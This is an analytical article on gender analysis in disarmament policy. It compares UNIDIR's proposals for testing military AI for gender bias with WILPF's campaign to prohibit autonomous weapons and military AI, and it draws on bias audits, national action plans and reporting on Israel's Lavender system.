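# Gender analysis of autonomous weapons and military AI in disarmament

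## Gender analysis in disarmament and the autonomous weapons talks

Gender-responsive disarmament is an approach to arms control that considers how weapons affect women, men, girls and boys differently, who takes part in decisions about weapons, and how ideas about masculinity and femininity shape both. Diplomats, researchers and campaigners developed it around nuclear weapons, small arms and landmines. More recently they have applied it to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and to military artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly, including surveillance, recruitment, logistics and software that advises commanders. Two organisations hold the main positions. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argued in a 2021 report for testing military AI for gender bias, while the Women's International League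 for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), through its disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, wants autonomous weapons prohibited.

Gender here, as distinct from biological sex, means the roles, behaviours and attributes that a society at a given time considers appropriate for women, men, girls, boys and non-binary people. A 2002 report by the UN Secretary-General, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *Gender and disarmament*, described gender roles as learned and changeable, which is why the field treats them as something policy can act on.

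A government can address one of harm, participation and norms while ignoring the others. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, found that many national plans address either women's participation in small arms control or the gendered impacts of armed violence. It argued that gender-responsive control needs both.

### Whom weapons harm, and how

The effects of nuclear weapons are a good reason to distinguish sex from gender. UNIDIR's *Gender, Development & Nuclear Weapons* (2016) separated the biological effects of ionising radiation from the social, economic and psychological effects of a detonation. Both differ between women and men, but for different reasons. A given dose of radiation causes more cancers in women than in men, and more in people exposed in early childhood than in those exposed as adults. The analysis should therefore include age too, and UNIDIR's *Gender and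 Nuclear Weapons* (2026) covers age-specific, sex-specific and gendered impacts together.

The social effects are harder to measure. Renata Dalaqua, who has led UNIDIR's work on gender, gives two examples in training slides on the GlobalNET platform. Women in Japan and the Marshall Islands faced intense stigma after exposure to radiation. Men in the Marshall Islands lost income and standing because restrictions on fishing and gathering food kept them from providing for their families. Neither harm would appear in a casualty count. States have since put part of this into law. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons acknowledges the disproportionate impact on women and girls and provides for gender-sensitive assistance to victims (Myrttinen, Mondesir and Terreros Lozano, *Closing Gaps*, 2025).

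### Who takes part

Participation is usually measured by counting delegates. Article 36 (2020), a British weapons-policy organisation, found in a provisional analysis of meetings from 2010 to 2014 that women made up only about a quarter of official country delegates and gave less than a fifth of the statements. UNIDIR's *Still behind the curve* (2023), first published in 2019, put women's average share of delegates at large meetings at 32 per cent, after four decades of increase. The newest figure is 34 per cent, from UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025), a summary of the institute's training for diplomats. That would be a gain of two percentage points in about six years, and possibly less, since the two averages may not cover the same meetings.

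The gender gap is wider among heads of delegation. Cecile Aptel, then UNIDIR's deputy director, said that women led one in five disarmament delegations, according to Global Issues' *Rights chief Bachelet back call for greater women’s role in disarmament talks* (2022). Because delegates may attend a conference without speaking, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also collects data on speakers.

For AI in particular, UNIDIR has responded with a training course, the Women in AI Fellowship, which began as a pilot in 2024. It brings women diplomats to Geneva for a week to study the technology, its biases, its military applications and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). UNIDIR's *Women's meaningful participation* records that the June 2026 edition took 33 women, from 32 countries and one regional organisation, out of more than 200 applicants. UNIDIR justifies the course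 by pointing to the underrepresentation of women in both diplomacy and AI. Women are about a third of the diplomats in most disarmament forums, less than a third of the AI workforce worldwide and less than a fifth of AI researchers. The course can increase the number of women who know the subject, but foreign ministries still decide whether to appoint them to delegations.

### How gender norms shape the use of weapons

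Men operate most weapons of every kind, but Myrttinen and colleagues judge the link between small arms and masculinity to be far more socially and culturally entrenched, and more visible, than the link for other weapons. The Philippines concluded in its 2023 plan on women, peace and security that efforts against gender-based violence have to involve men, since men hold most of the arms. Gender norms also affect women who manage stockpiles or dispose of ammunition. Many of their colleagues regard the field as masculine, and the women report struggling to be accepted, especially early in their careers.

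Article 7(4) of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires a state assessing an arms export to take into account the risk that someone will use the weapons to commit or facilitate serious acts of gender-based violence, meaning violence against people because of their gender. WILPF campaigned for the provision. Medact, a British health charity, says that Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, led the campaign. In 2023 Mexico, Spain and the Small Arms Survey presented a working paper on how parties could use the treaty to reduce armed violence against people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity.

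The provision's effect is hard to establish because governments keep export licensing confidential. Myrttinen and colleagues could cite one limited survey, by the campaign coalition Control Arms, in which several parties indicated that they consider the criterion and one confirmed denying transfers on gender grounds. States have accepted a gender clause in a binding weapons treaty, but there is very little public evidence that it has changed what they export.

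### Resolution 1325 and the national action plans

Much of this work refers to the UN's Women, Peace and Security agenda, which began with Security Council resolution 1325 in 2000. According to UNODA's *Disarmament and gender*, the Council acknowledged in the resolution that armed conflict affects women and girls disproportionately and uniquely, and called for women's full involvement in peace and security. *Lost in Translation* (Dalaqua, 2020) places women's right to participate at the core of the resolution. Ten more resolutions followed. Policymakers commonly divide the agenda into four pillars: women's participation in decisions, the prevention of violence, the protection of women and girls and their rights, and relief and recovery after conflict.

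The Women, Peace and Security agenda concerns armed conflict but has dealt little with weapons. Only five of the 78 states that spoke in the Security Council's annual debate on the agenda in 2022 discussed disarmament or arms control, according to UNODA's yearbook, and those five mostly meant small arms.

Governments carry out the agenda through national action plans, which *Closing Gaps*, published by UNIDIR in December 2025, examined. Myrttinen and colleagues collected 197 plans that 106 states and territories had adopted between 2005 and 2024, ran a keyword search on the English texts, and sorted the hits by theme. They also interviewed 39 experts and discussed the draft at a workshop in Geneva.

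| Theme in the plan | Plans (of 197) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any arms control or disarmament term | 143 | 73% |
| Arms control and disarmament in general | 114 | 58% |
| Small arms, light weapons and ammunition | 62 | 31% |
| Mines, cluster munitions, explosive remnants | 39 | 20% |
| Disarmament treaties and diplomacy | 25 | 13% |
| Emerging technologies | 16 | 8% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 14 | 7% |
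| "Autonomous weapons" or "military AI" | 0 | 0% |

"Emerging technologies" in these plans mostly means cybersecurity. Only two countries' national plans, both from 2023, mention AI of any kind. Canada's refers to the threat of bias in AI and machine learning, and the Philippine plan mentions AI alongside digital peacebuilding and cybersecurity.

The coding was binary, so a plan with one passing reference counts the same as one with a budget and indicators. The references also appear more often in introductions than among proposed actions. PeaceWomen, WILPF's programme on women, peace and security, applied a stricter test in its *2019 National Action on Women, Peace and Security*. It counted only plans that paired references to disarmament with specific actions, and found 25 of 83, or 30 per cent. The samples differ, but 30 per cent is probably the better guide to how many governments had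 planned to act on disarmament.

*Closing Gaps* also reports that the share of plans with arms control content rose in the most recent period, but by its own counts the share was 71 per cent in both 2015–2019 (52 of 73 plans) and 2020–2024 (37 of 52). The share was higher among the earliest plans, from 2005–2009, at 80 per cent (16 of 20).

The zero for autonomous weapons is harder to dispute. A keyword search can miss indirect language, and some plans were unavailable, but the study is unlikely to have missed a serious commitment on the subject. Its interviews suggest why there was none. People in arms control seemed more open to the women's agenda than people working on that agenda were to arms control. Groups that work on women's rights have more immediate problems than autonomous weapons, which the study says have minimal everyday relevance to them. Some of those groups also refused on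 principle to engage with arms control, because they did not want to legitimise militarised institutions. UNIDIR has since turned to regional frameworks in *Regional action on women, peace and security* (2026), a series of online briefings.

In the General Assembly, gender language is more common but may have peaked. UNODA found it in 38 per cent of the 61 disarmament resolutions the Assembly adopted in 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *Civil society statement on gender intersectionality and disarmament* (2025) gives 33.8 per cent for the 2024 First Committee, where states negotiate those resolutions, and warns of a global backlash against women's and LGBTQ+ rights. The drop may partly reflect different counting methods, since the figures come from two organisations.

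### A research institute and a campaign

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, with its own statute and board of trustees, and it depends on voluntary contributions. In 2025 it had 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). It publishes research, trains diplomats and supports expert negotiations, including those on autonomous weapons. Its Gender and Disarmament Programme produces studies, factsheets and resource packs to help governments apply a gender perspective across arms control, according to staff in UN Women's *Interview with UNIDIR*. Canada, Germany, Ireland, Malta and Norway supported the programme when *Closing Gaps* was published, and twelve governments and Microsoft funded the 2026 fellowship. UNIDIR's publications carry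 a notice that the views in them belong to the individual authors, so a UNIDIR report is not UN policy.

WILPF is a feminist peace organisation that opposes all war and violence. Reaching Critical Will follows disarmament meetings, delivers statements and presses governments on its behalf. WILPF was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks to outlaw autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* describes daily reports from each UN meeting on these weapons. Reaching Critical Will does similar work on other weapons, and its *NPT News in Review* (2026) is a newsletter for the spring 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a statement for that conference, WILPF (2026) called nuclear weapons "instruments of structural violence", language that would be unlikely to appear in a UNIDIR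 factsheet.

An institute that takes money from all five permanent members of the Security Council, and needs every delegation to keep talking to it, has good reason to offer findings that governments can use whatever their position on a ban, while a campaign argues for a chosen outcome. This difference affects which questions they ask more than how reliable their facts are. Article 36 drew substantially on Reaching Critical Will's data for its count of delegates, and Ireland has funded the work of both UNIDIR and WILPF. Campaigners also put subjects on the agenda that institutes later study. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on recent initiatives to bring WPS into disarmament processes*, doubted that any of the recent progress on gender would have happened without civil society proposing it. Acheson is a campaigner, but the history of the Arms Trade Treaty clause gives this view some support.

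### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon, which diplomats in Geneva call a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), selects and engages targets by itself after activation. An ordinary armed drone is not one because, as Reaching Critical Will explains, a human operator flies it, selects the target and chooses when to fire. AI that advises a human is not one either. It may sort surveillance data and propose a target, but a person still has to decide on the attack, even if there is little time to do so. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols that each state can choose whether to join. The parties began with informal expert meetings in 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).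 Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, and organisations such as WILPF can attend and speak but not take part in decisions. The group discusses and drafts text, in recent years based on a chair's draft that is revised as talks proceed, known as the rolling text. It reports to the parties, who took their latest decision on the talks in November 2026. Both the group and the parties work by consensus, so a single state can block any sentence in an agreed document, including one on gender.

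## The UNIDIR report's case for testing military AI for gender bias

Katherine Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, argued that armed forces should check AI systems for gender bias from the first data collection to retirement, and that the checks should cover recruitment and logistics software as well as weapons. UNIDIR published the report with its usual notice that the views are the author's own. Chandler teaches at Georgetown University and has written a book on drone warfare. She reviewed about ten years of research on gender and machine learning, most of it on civilian systems, and worked out what the findings could mean for armed forces, but she did not test a military system.

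### How bias enters a system

Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, fits a statistical model to examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Chandler uses "gender bias" to mean the privileging of one gender over others. This differs from the statistical meaning of bias, which is a systematic difference between a data set and the population it describes. A data set can match the population exactly and still contain gender bias, because the population is unequal.

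For example, Smith and Rustagi (2021) recall in *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* that lenders once used gender and marital status to decide who was creditworthy. By the time lenders switched to more neutral criteria, women had more limited financial histories and found it harder to get credit. A model trained on past credit limits will offer women less credit, even if the records contain no errors. The same could happen in military recruitment. Few women have served in most armed forces, so a program that looks for candidates who resemble past recruits may pass over qualified women, and adding more records of the same kind would not help.

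Bias has sources besides an unequal society, and Chandler traces it through a system's whole life, starting with data collection. About 40 per cent of people had no internet access when she wrote, and most of them were women and girls, so a collection of online pictures or text will underrepresent them. More than half the pictures in ImageNet, a database of 14 million images that researchers used to develop image recognition, came from the United States and Britain. China and India together supplied less than 3 per cent.

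Someone then has to label the data. Online pieceworkers sorted ImageNet's pictures into more than 20,000 categories, and a 2019 review found slurs among the categories for people. Other labels reflected one culture's idea of what is normal. Software trained on ImageNet labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride and a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

In training, an algorithm searches for the patterns that best predict the labels. It can pick up and strengthen a stereotype, as happened when a model trained on Google News articles linked "computer scientist" with men. A variable may also mean different things for different groups. One US program for predicting reoffending overestimated the risk that women would reoffend, and follow-up research found that the data it used as stand-ins for risk had different meanings depending on a person's race or gender.

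Evaluation should catch such faults, but only if the test data differ from the training data. Object-recognition software that scored 97 per cent on ImageNet scored 50 to 55 per cent on photographs of objects tipped on their sides or lying in cluttered rooms. Once a system is in use, operators may trust it too much to question its output, and the decisions they make with it become data for the next version. Disposal also matters because data can outlast the system. Chandler is particularly worried that records armed forces collect during relief missions could later be used against the people in them.

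### The civilian evidence

Chandler's broadest figure comes from the same article as the credit example. Of about 133 biased AI systems that Smith and Rustagi had collected, dating from 1988 to 2021, 59 (44 per cent) showed gender bias and 34 (26 per cent) showed both gender and racial bias. The collection, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* tracker, includes only documented examples of bias. The 44 per cent is therefore gender's share of the known cases and does not measure how common gender bias is in AI as a whole. Chandler reported the figure correctly, but UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho, dropped the word "biased" and described a review of 133 AI systems of which 44 per cent exhibit gender bias, which most readers would take for a prevalence rate.

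Chandler's best-known example is Gender Shades, an audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs of their faces. Error rates were under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 35 per cent for darker-skinned women. Chandler calls the programs facial recognition, but identifying a person is a different task from classifying their gender, and a program can be good at one and poor at the other. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a follow-up study found that the companies had responded to the audit by updating their systems and had substantially reduced the gaps, above all for darker-skinned women. Because public testing led to these repairs, the example supports Chandler's case for testing as well as her claim that such systems can be biased.

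### Error gaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent models usually name a person's gender correctly from a clear photograph, though they tend to be slightly more accurate for men. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that handle text, images and sound, using 120 photographs per group. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) has similar figures for another model, LLaVA, on a different set of faces.

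| Model | Errors on women | Errors on men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA | 5.2% | 2.5% |

Six photographs account for Gemini's whole gap, so chance may explain it. Phi did far worse on a second set of images, where it was right only 49 per cent of the time. The figures also average over all women, so they aren't directly comparable with the 35 per cent for darker-skinned women in Gender Shades. Accuracy for that group remains hard to test, as *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) found few darker skin tones in any of the face data sets it examined, including those built for fairness audits.

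Results are much worse when the picture is unclear. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models more than 800 generated images of faceless or obscured figures at work. Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the scene. When told to guess, they mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually do. The models called the hairdresser male in 88 to 97 per cent of images, although about 92 per cent of US hairdressers are women. The models were small and the forced guess is artificial. Still, a figure in heavy clothing seen from behind is closer than a portrait to what a military camera records.

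Audits of British police facial recognition test how well it finds a particular person. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program that police run on their national database, using 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 3.8 per cent of women and 1.5 per cent of men. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, a difference that comparing all women with all men would largely have hidden. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 92 per cent of searches for people who were in the database.

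The size of the bias therefore depended on a setting that the police controlled. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and won permission to use the biased one. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A newer program for live video did better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Gender and ethnicity made no significant difference at a threshold that some police deployments have used, but they affected false alerts at lower thresholds. Only three volunteers set off a false alert at the higher threshold, too few to reveal a difference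 even if there is one.

Speech recognition has changed most. Chandler cited a 2016 study in which software was 70 per cent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. *AHELM* (2025) found no significant difference between male and female speakers for most of the models it tested, and the few exceptions favoured women. On one data set in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), error rates were far higher for men than for women. Chandler's statement that voice recognition works better for men was reasonable in 2021 but no longer holds as a general rule.

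### From civilian software to targeting

Chandler's main military example is a thought experiment about the war in Afghanistan, where gender and age often determined whether someone counted as an acceptable target. In it, developers train a model on records of that war to distinguish combatants from civilians, as international humanitarian law requires every attacker to do. The records would mark men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants. The model would turn judgements that soldiers made in particular circumstances into a general rule and apply it to civilian men.

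In a hypothetical district of 100 men, 10 are fighters, and soldiers have recorded 30 men as threats, including all 10 fighters. A model that reproduces these records perfectly will score 100 per cent when its developers test it against them, but it will also mark 20 civilians as threats. The labels record whom soldiers suspected, and there may be no separate record of who was actually fighting.

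Deleting gender from the data would not remove the rule, because a model can reconstruct it from head coverings, clothing and weapons, which all correlate with gender. The experiment by Marin-Llobet and colleagues offers some support for this, since changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the models' internal association with men. How people dress and whether they carry weapons also vary by region, so a rule that fitted Afghanistan might fail in another war. The model might also overlook women who fight, and an enemy who knew this could disguise fighters as women.

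Chandler also predicts gender bias outside targeting. A translation program might label an unidentified person as male for intelligence officers, a voice-control system might fail to recognize a woman pilot's speech, and an automated relief system might make no provision for women and girls. Her one case of a weapon in use is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that may have engaged retreating forces in Libya in 2020 without an operator. No information about the drone's model was public, so the case is not evidence of gender bias.

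The strongest reason to expect civilian faults in military systems is that developers reuse civilian data and models. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain or its faces. Battlefield conditions would probably add errors. Grother (2026), who heads face-recognition testing at the US standards institute NIST, explained in the talk *Face Recognition* that the technology has improved greatly but works within limits of pose, lighting and resolution. Very low-resolution images can produce false matches, and error rates still differ between demographic groups.

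Military tasks, however, often differ from the civilian ones. A program that misjudges someone's gender does not necessarily mistake a civilian for a fighter, and a weapon that homes in on radar signals does not examine people at all. The reversal in speech recognition shows that even the direction of a gap can vary. The civilian evidence is good enough to justify testing military systems, but not to predict how large their errors will be or whom they will affect. Such tests have also become more urgent since Chandler described military AI as being in the early stages of development. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes armed forces fielding it worldwide, including software that speeds up American targeting in the war against Iran.

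### The proposed review

In Chandler's review, developers would first document why they assembled each data set, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. They would then test the model by gender, age and race, and by combinations of these, since an average can conceal a large error in a small group. In her example, a breakdown of a smile-detection program's results showed that it wrongly detected smiles on older men far more often than on other people. Its developers could then train it on more pictures of older men.

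Independent evaluators would repeat the tests in scenarios that differ from the training data. At least one evaluator should be a gender expert, working with computer scientists, lawyers and policymakers, and the team should hear from the people who will operate the system. For some systems that identify people, Chandler proposes an international committee, whose members might notice when a model applies one culture's norms to everyone. The results would go to personnel trained well enough to understand the model's weaknesses. The review would also cover non-lethal systems, and she asks for particular care with those intended for relief and recovery. The data would be securely disposed of at the end.

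Chandler does not set a pass mark or say who could stop a system that fails. This is a serious gap, because in the British police case an audit measured the bias and the users still had reasons to prefer the less accurate setting. Equal error rates would not be enough either, since a system can be equally bad for everyone. Chandler wanted government regulation to back the tests, and cited research that found ethics guidelines often served to deflect regulation.

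Chandler proposed testing in addition to prohibition. She endorsed the limits on autonomous weapons that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had proposed, and wrote that military AI with the potential to continue or worsen gender-based harm should face a moratorium or a ban. Read literally, that would cover a great many systems. She wanted a review as well mainly because a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave surveillance, recruitment and logistics software untouched. She was less confident about targeting. The people a targeting system must represent accurately are also people it may help to kill, and she saw no straightforward technical fix. This difficulty is central to WILPF's case for prohibition.

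### From a gender review to the law of war

In the 2024 factsheet, Mohan and Cho condense Chandler's analysis into two pages for diplomats. They group the sources of bias into three: poor data, models that introduce or worsen bias, and people who build their own prejudices into a system or overlook those already there. They warn that an autonomous weapon might take a civilian man for a combatant or fail to recognise a woman as human, though like Chandler they infer this from examples of civilian AI.

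Many states already examine whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. Mohan and Cho's most practical addition is to make gender reviews part of that process, along with audits, better data and training for personnel. A defence ministry could do this without creating a new body. However, a weapons review would not normally cover recruitment or relief software, which Chandler deliberately included. Mohan and Cho's list of actions also contains no ban or moratorium.

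DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) greatly strengthened the legal connection. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police, held a roundtable on 9 March 2026 with Canada's UN mission and the Canadian Red Cross. The 36 experts included military lawyers, defence ministry officials, an employee of the defence company Helsing, and Mohan and Dalaqua from UNIDIR. No one from WILPF was on the participant list.

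Participants at the roundtable argued that armed forces need gender analysis to obey rules that already bind them. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A biased system may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants because it classifies civilians as threats, such as young men who carry guns for hunting or a ceremony, or because it does not recognise civilians' dialect and so fails to register them at all. To estimate civilian harm, a commander has to know who is likely to be in an area and when, which often differs between women and men. Unintended bias can still lead to an unlawful attack, and DCAF records the view that negligence in finding or reducing bias can too.

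This is a better argument for a military audience than an appeal to equality, because a commander cannot treat the law of war as optional. It also gives the review a clearer purpose, since testers would ask whether a particular system's errors prevent lawful targeting, which is a more exact question than whether the system privileges one gender. But it again narrows the scope, because a recruitment program that rejects qualified women does not breach the law of war.

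Participants suggested using training data from the area of operations, providing access to the data behind a system, and writing contracts that require companies to comply with humanitarian law. They also wanted commanders to learn to question a system's recommendations, since a tired operator under time pressure may simply approve them. But DCAF acknowledges that nobody has yet produced evidence that the necessary safeguards are possible, and some participants insisted that no safeguard could make certain uses lawful. There was also concern that applying the Women, Peace and Security agenda to autonomous weapons could help to legitimise weapons that many of its supporters want to ban.

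## WILPF's case for prohibition and the dispute over correcting bias

WILPF's case for prohibition is mainly about the purpose of autonomous weapons and only partly about the quality of their data. *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* and *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence* set out this case, and Acheson (2020) introduced both papers in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*. Reaching Critical Will published them in October 2020, the year before Chandler's report, with support from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

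### Patriarchy, abstraction and impunity

*Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* is about militarised masculinity, a social ideal that ties manhood to strength, dominance and readiness to use violence. Acheson thinks states that prize this ideal come to see weapons as security and disarmament as weakness. Acheson's essay for the Center for War Studies, *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, gives nuclear weapons as an example. Carol Cohn, who began studying nuclear strategists in 1984, showed with two co-authors how disarmament became associated with femininity, weakness and irrationality, while acquiring nuclear weapons was seen as strong and rational.

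Engineers who work in such a culture build its assumptions into their products, whatever their gender. An autonomous weapon would apply those assumptions through a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that represents a target, such as a heat signature, a shape or a face. Acheson calls these weapons "categorisation machines" because they would sort people by such markers and attack them without establishing who they are. No soldier would have to look at a particular person and decide to kill them. Acheson calls this the abstraction of violence and thinks it began with armed drones, whose operators sit thousands of miles from danger. On this view, a government that risks none of its own soldiers will use force more readily.

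*Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence* adds the problem of impunity. Courts already punish little of the gender-based violence in war, and Acheson expects autonomous weapons to make accountability harder. A victim's family might not know whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, and the machine itself cannot be imprisoned. Provan (2025), in *Militarising Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy in Berlin, notes that people remain legally responsible for their decisions even when software has advised them. This answers part of the problem, but proving what a commander knew about an opaque system would still be difficult.

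Acheson's definitions allow gender to vary between periods and cultures, which counters the objection that this analysis treats masculinity as the same everywhere. They also describe patriarchy as a hierarchy that ranks people by race, sexuality, religion and disability as well as gender. Militarised masculinity is an ideal that institutions reward but many men do not share. Provan adds, following the philosopher Judith Butler, that men have to keep performing it, so it cannot simply be their nature. There is some evidence that the ideal affects the diplomacy. *A 'Male' Future?* (2018), an analysis of the language in texts from the Geneva talks, found that arguments against a ban tended to portray the countries willing to use these weapons as male protectors.

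That is evidence about how people talk, however, and governments have other reasons to want autonomous weapons, such as losing fewer soldiers. Acheson also makes predictions that allow little variation, including that the categories in these weapons "will be patriarchal and racist". The claim about civilian men is easier to support, because it requires only that one armed force, in one war, treats being male as evidence of being a fighter.

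### Men as presumed combatants

The older evidence comes from American "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Officials in the Obama administration told the New York Times in 2012 that the government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Provan cites this as evidence that US forces used gender to decide whom they could attack. However, the officials were describing how the government counted the dead. This rule understates civilian deaths and so may encourage more strikes, but it does not prove that operators chose targets by sex. Acheson had made the stronger claim in The Nation in 2018, writing that signature strikes used "military-age male" both to select targets and to justify the killings afterwards.

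*Sex and Drone Strikes*, a 2014 study by Acheson and colleagues for Reaching Critical Will and Article 36, examined the use of sex as a proxy for being a militant. Acheson (2025) sets out the current version of the argument in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. An attacker who uses this proxy may have no hostility to men as such, but Acheson still calls the attack gender-based violence because the attacker decided that the victim could be killed partly on the basis of his gender. The harm also extends beyond the strike. If everyone expects men to fight, civilian men face more forced recruitment, arbitrary detention and summary execution, while women are seen as needing protection and find it harder to gain political authority.

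Most fighters are men, so sex can be a useful clue to whether someone is a combatant, but most men in a war zone may still be civilians. Humanitarian law requires an attacker who is in doubt about a person's status to treat that person as a civilian. A rule that counts men as combatants until someone proves otherwise reverses that presumption.

More recent evidence comes from Gaza, and most of what campaigners say about it comes from a single investigation. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, put the number at up to 37,000. Lavender rated each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

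In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), Abraham wrote that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check the reasons for a choice or the raw intelligence. One source said staff were often only a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. They knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, according to the text quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. If that rate held for a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

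The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but disputed the account of the human role. It said that the data were only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions about targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The public evidence for the 20-second figure is testimony about the early part of the war from sources Abraham did not name.

Campaigners have sometimes gone beyond these limits. WILPF (2025) told UN consultations in New York that humans "only check if the name is male", presenting this as the general practice. Provan changed "approximately" 10 per cent to "at least" 10 per cent. Provan also wrote that Israel had attacked over 25,000 of the 37,000 suspects by December 2023, but cited a 2023 article that predates Abraham's disclosure of Lavender's list. The 25,000 were probably targets of every kind, including buildings.

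Both sides say that people approved and carried out the bombing, so Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to Abraham, human reviewers rather than the software checked whether a target was male. That check would have stopped a strike on a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not one on a civilian man listed by mistake. The case is therefore good evidence that an armed force using AI can presume that men are legitimate targets. It is weaker evidence that the software itself was biased by gender, because no one has published its error rates for men and women.

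This evidence also fits awkwardly with part of WILPF's message. The same statement in New York warned that autonomous weapons could harm women and girls in particular, but the direct victims of a military-age-male rule are men. Women are still harmed when the target is bombed at home. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a man marked as a target entered his family's house, and the bombing often killed his relatives too.

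### From autonomous weapons to all military AI

WILPF now demands more than a treaty limited to autonomous weapons, which would leave a system like Lavender in use. Its *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (May 2024) mainly recommended a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. WILPF also urged governments, campaigners and technology workers to keep AI-enabled technologies from armed forces and police, and to prevent software-generated kill lists. In the April 2025 submission, Acheson opposed all military use of AI and called for a global prohibition.

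The change came partly from the General Assembly's request for views on military AI, which focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. A submission confined to those weapons would not have answered it. Acheson also added arguments about personal data and about the energy and water that data centres consume, and expanded WILPF's earlier criticism of companies that profit from war. WILPF has kept the narrower demand. Its May 2025 statement asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons and a moratorium on their development until states agree on one. *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* (Acheson, 2025) described both bans as long-standing WILPF positions.

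Chandler and Acheson agree that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the military AI that matters. Chandler proposed testing the software such a ban would not cover, including programs for recruitment and relief. Acheson thinks governance is too weak to restrain the companies and governments that gain from military AI, and would end its use altogether. This demand is simple and avoids disputes over how much human involvement is enough. But it would also forbid uses that few people would call violent, such as scheduling medical supplies, and Acheson's arguments about targeting do not show why those should stop. Forbidding them is easier to justify from WILPF's general opposition to armed force.

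### Would machines commit less sexual violence?

According to a WILPF guide for activists (2021), some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines would behave better than soldiers because they would not rape or go on a rampage out of revenge. In its 2024 submission, WILPF replied that states and armed groups have ordered soldiers to commit sexual violence and could program a machine to do the same.

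A 2015 article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) makes this reply in more detail. The claim that robots do not rape assumes that wartime rape results from lust or rage when discipline breaks down, but research has found that armed groups also use it strategically against civilians. International criminal law defines rape to include penetration with any object, so a machine could physically commit it. A robot also cannot refuse an illegal order to rape, as a soldier can. Another PRIO text credits the political scientist Charli Carpenter with this rebuttal and adds that accepting the original claim could undo hard-won recognition of how armed groups use rape in war.

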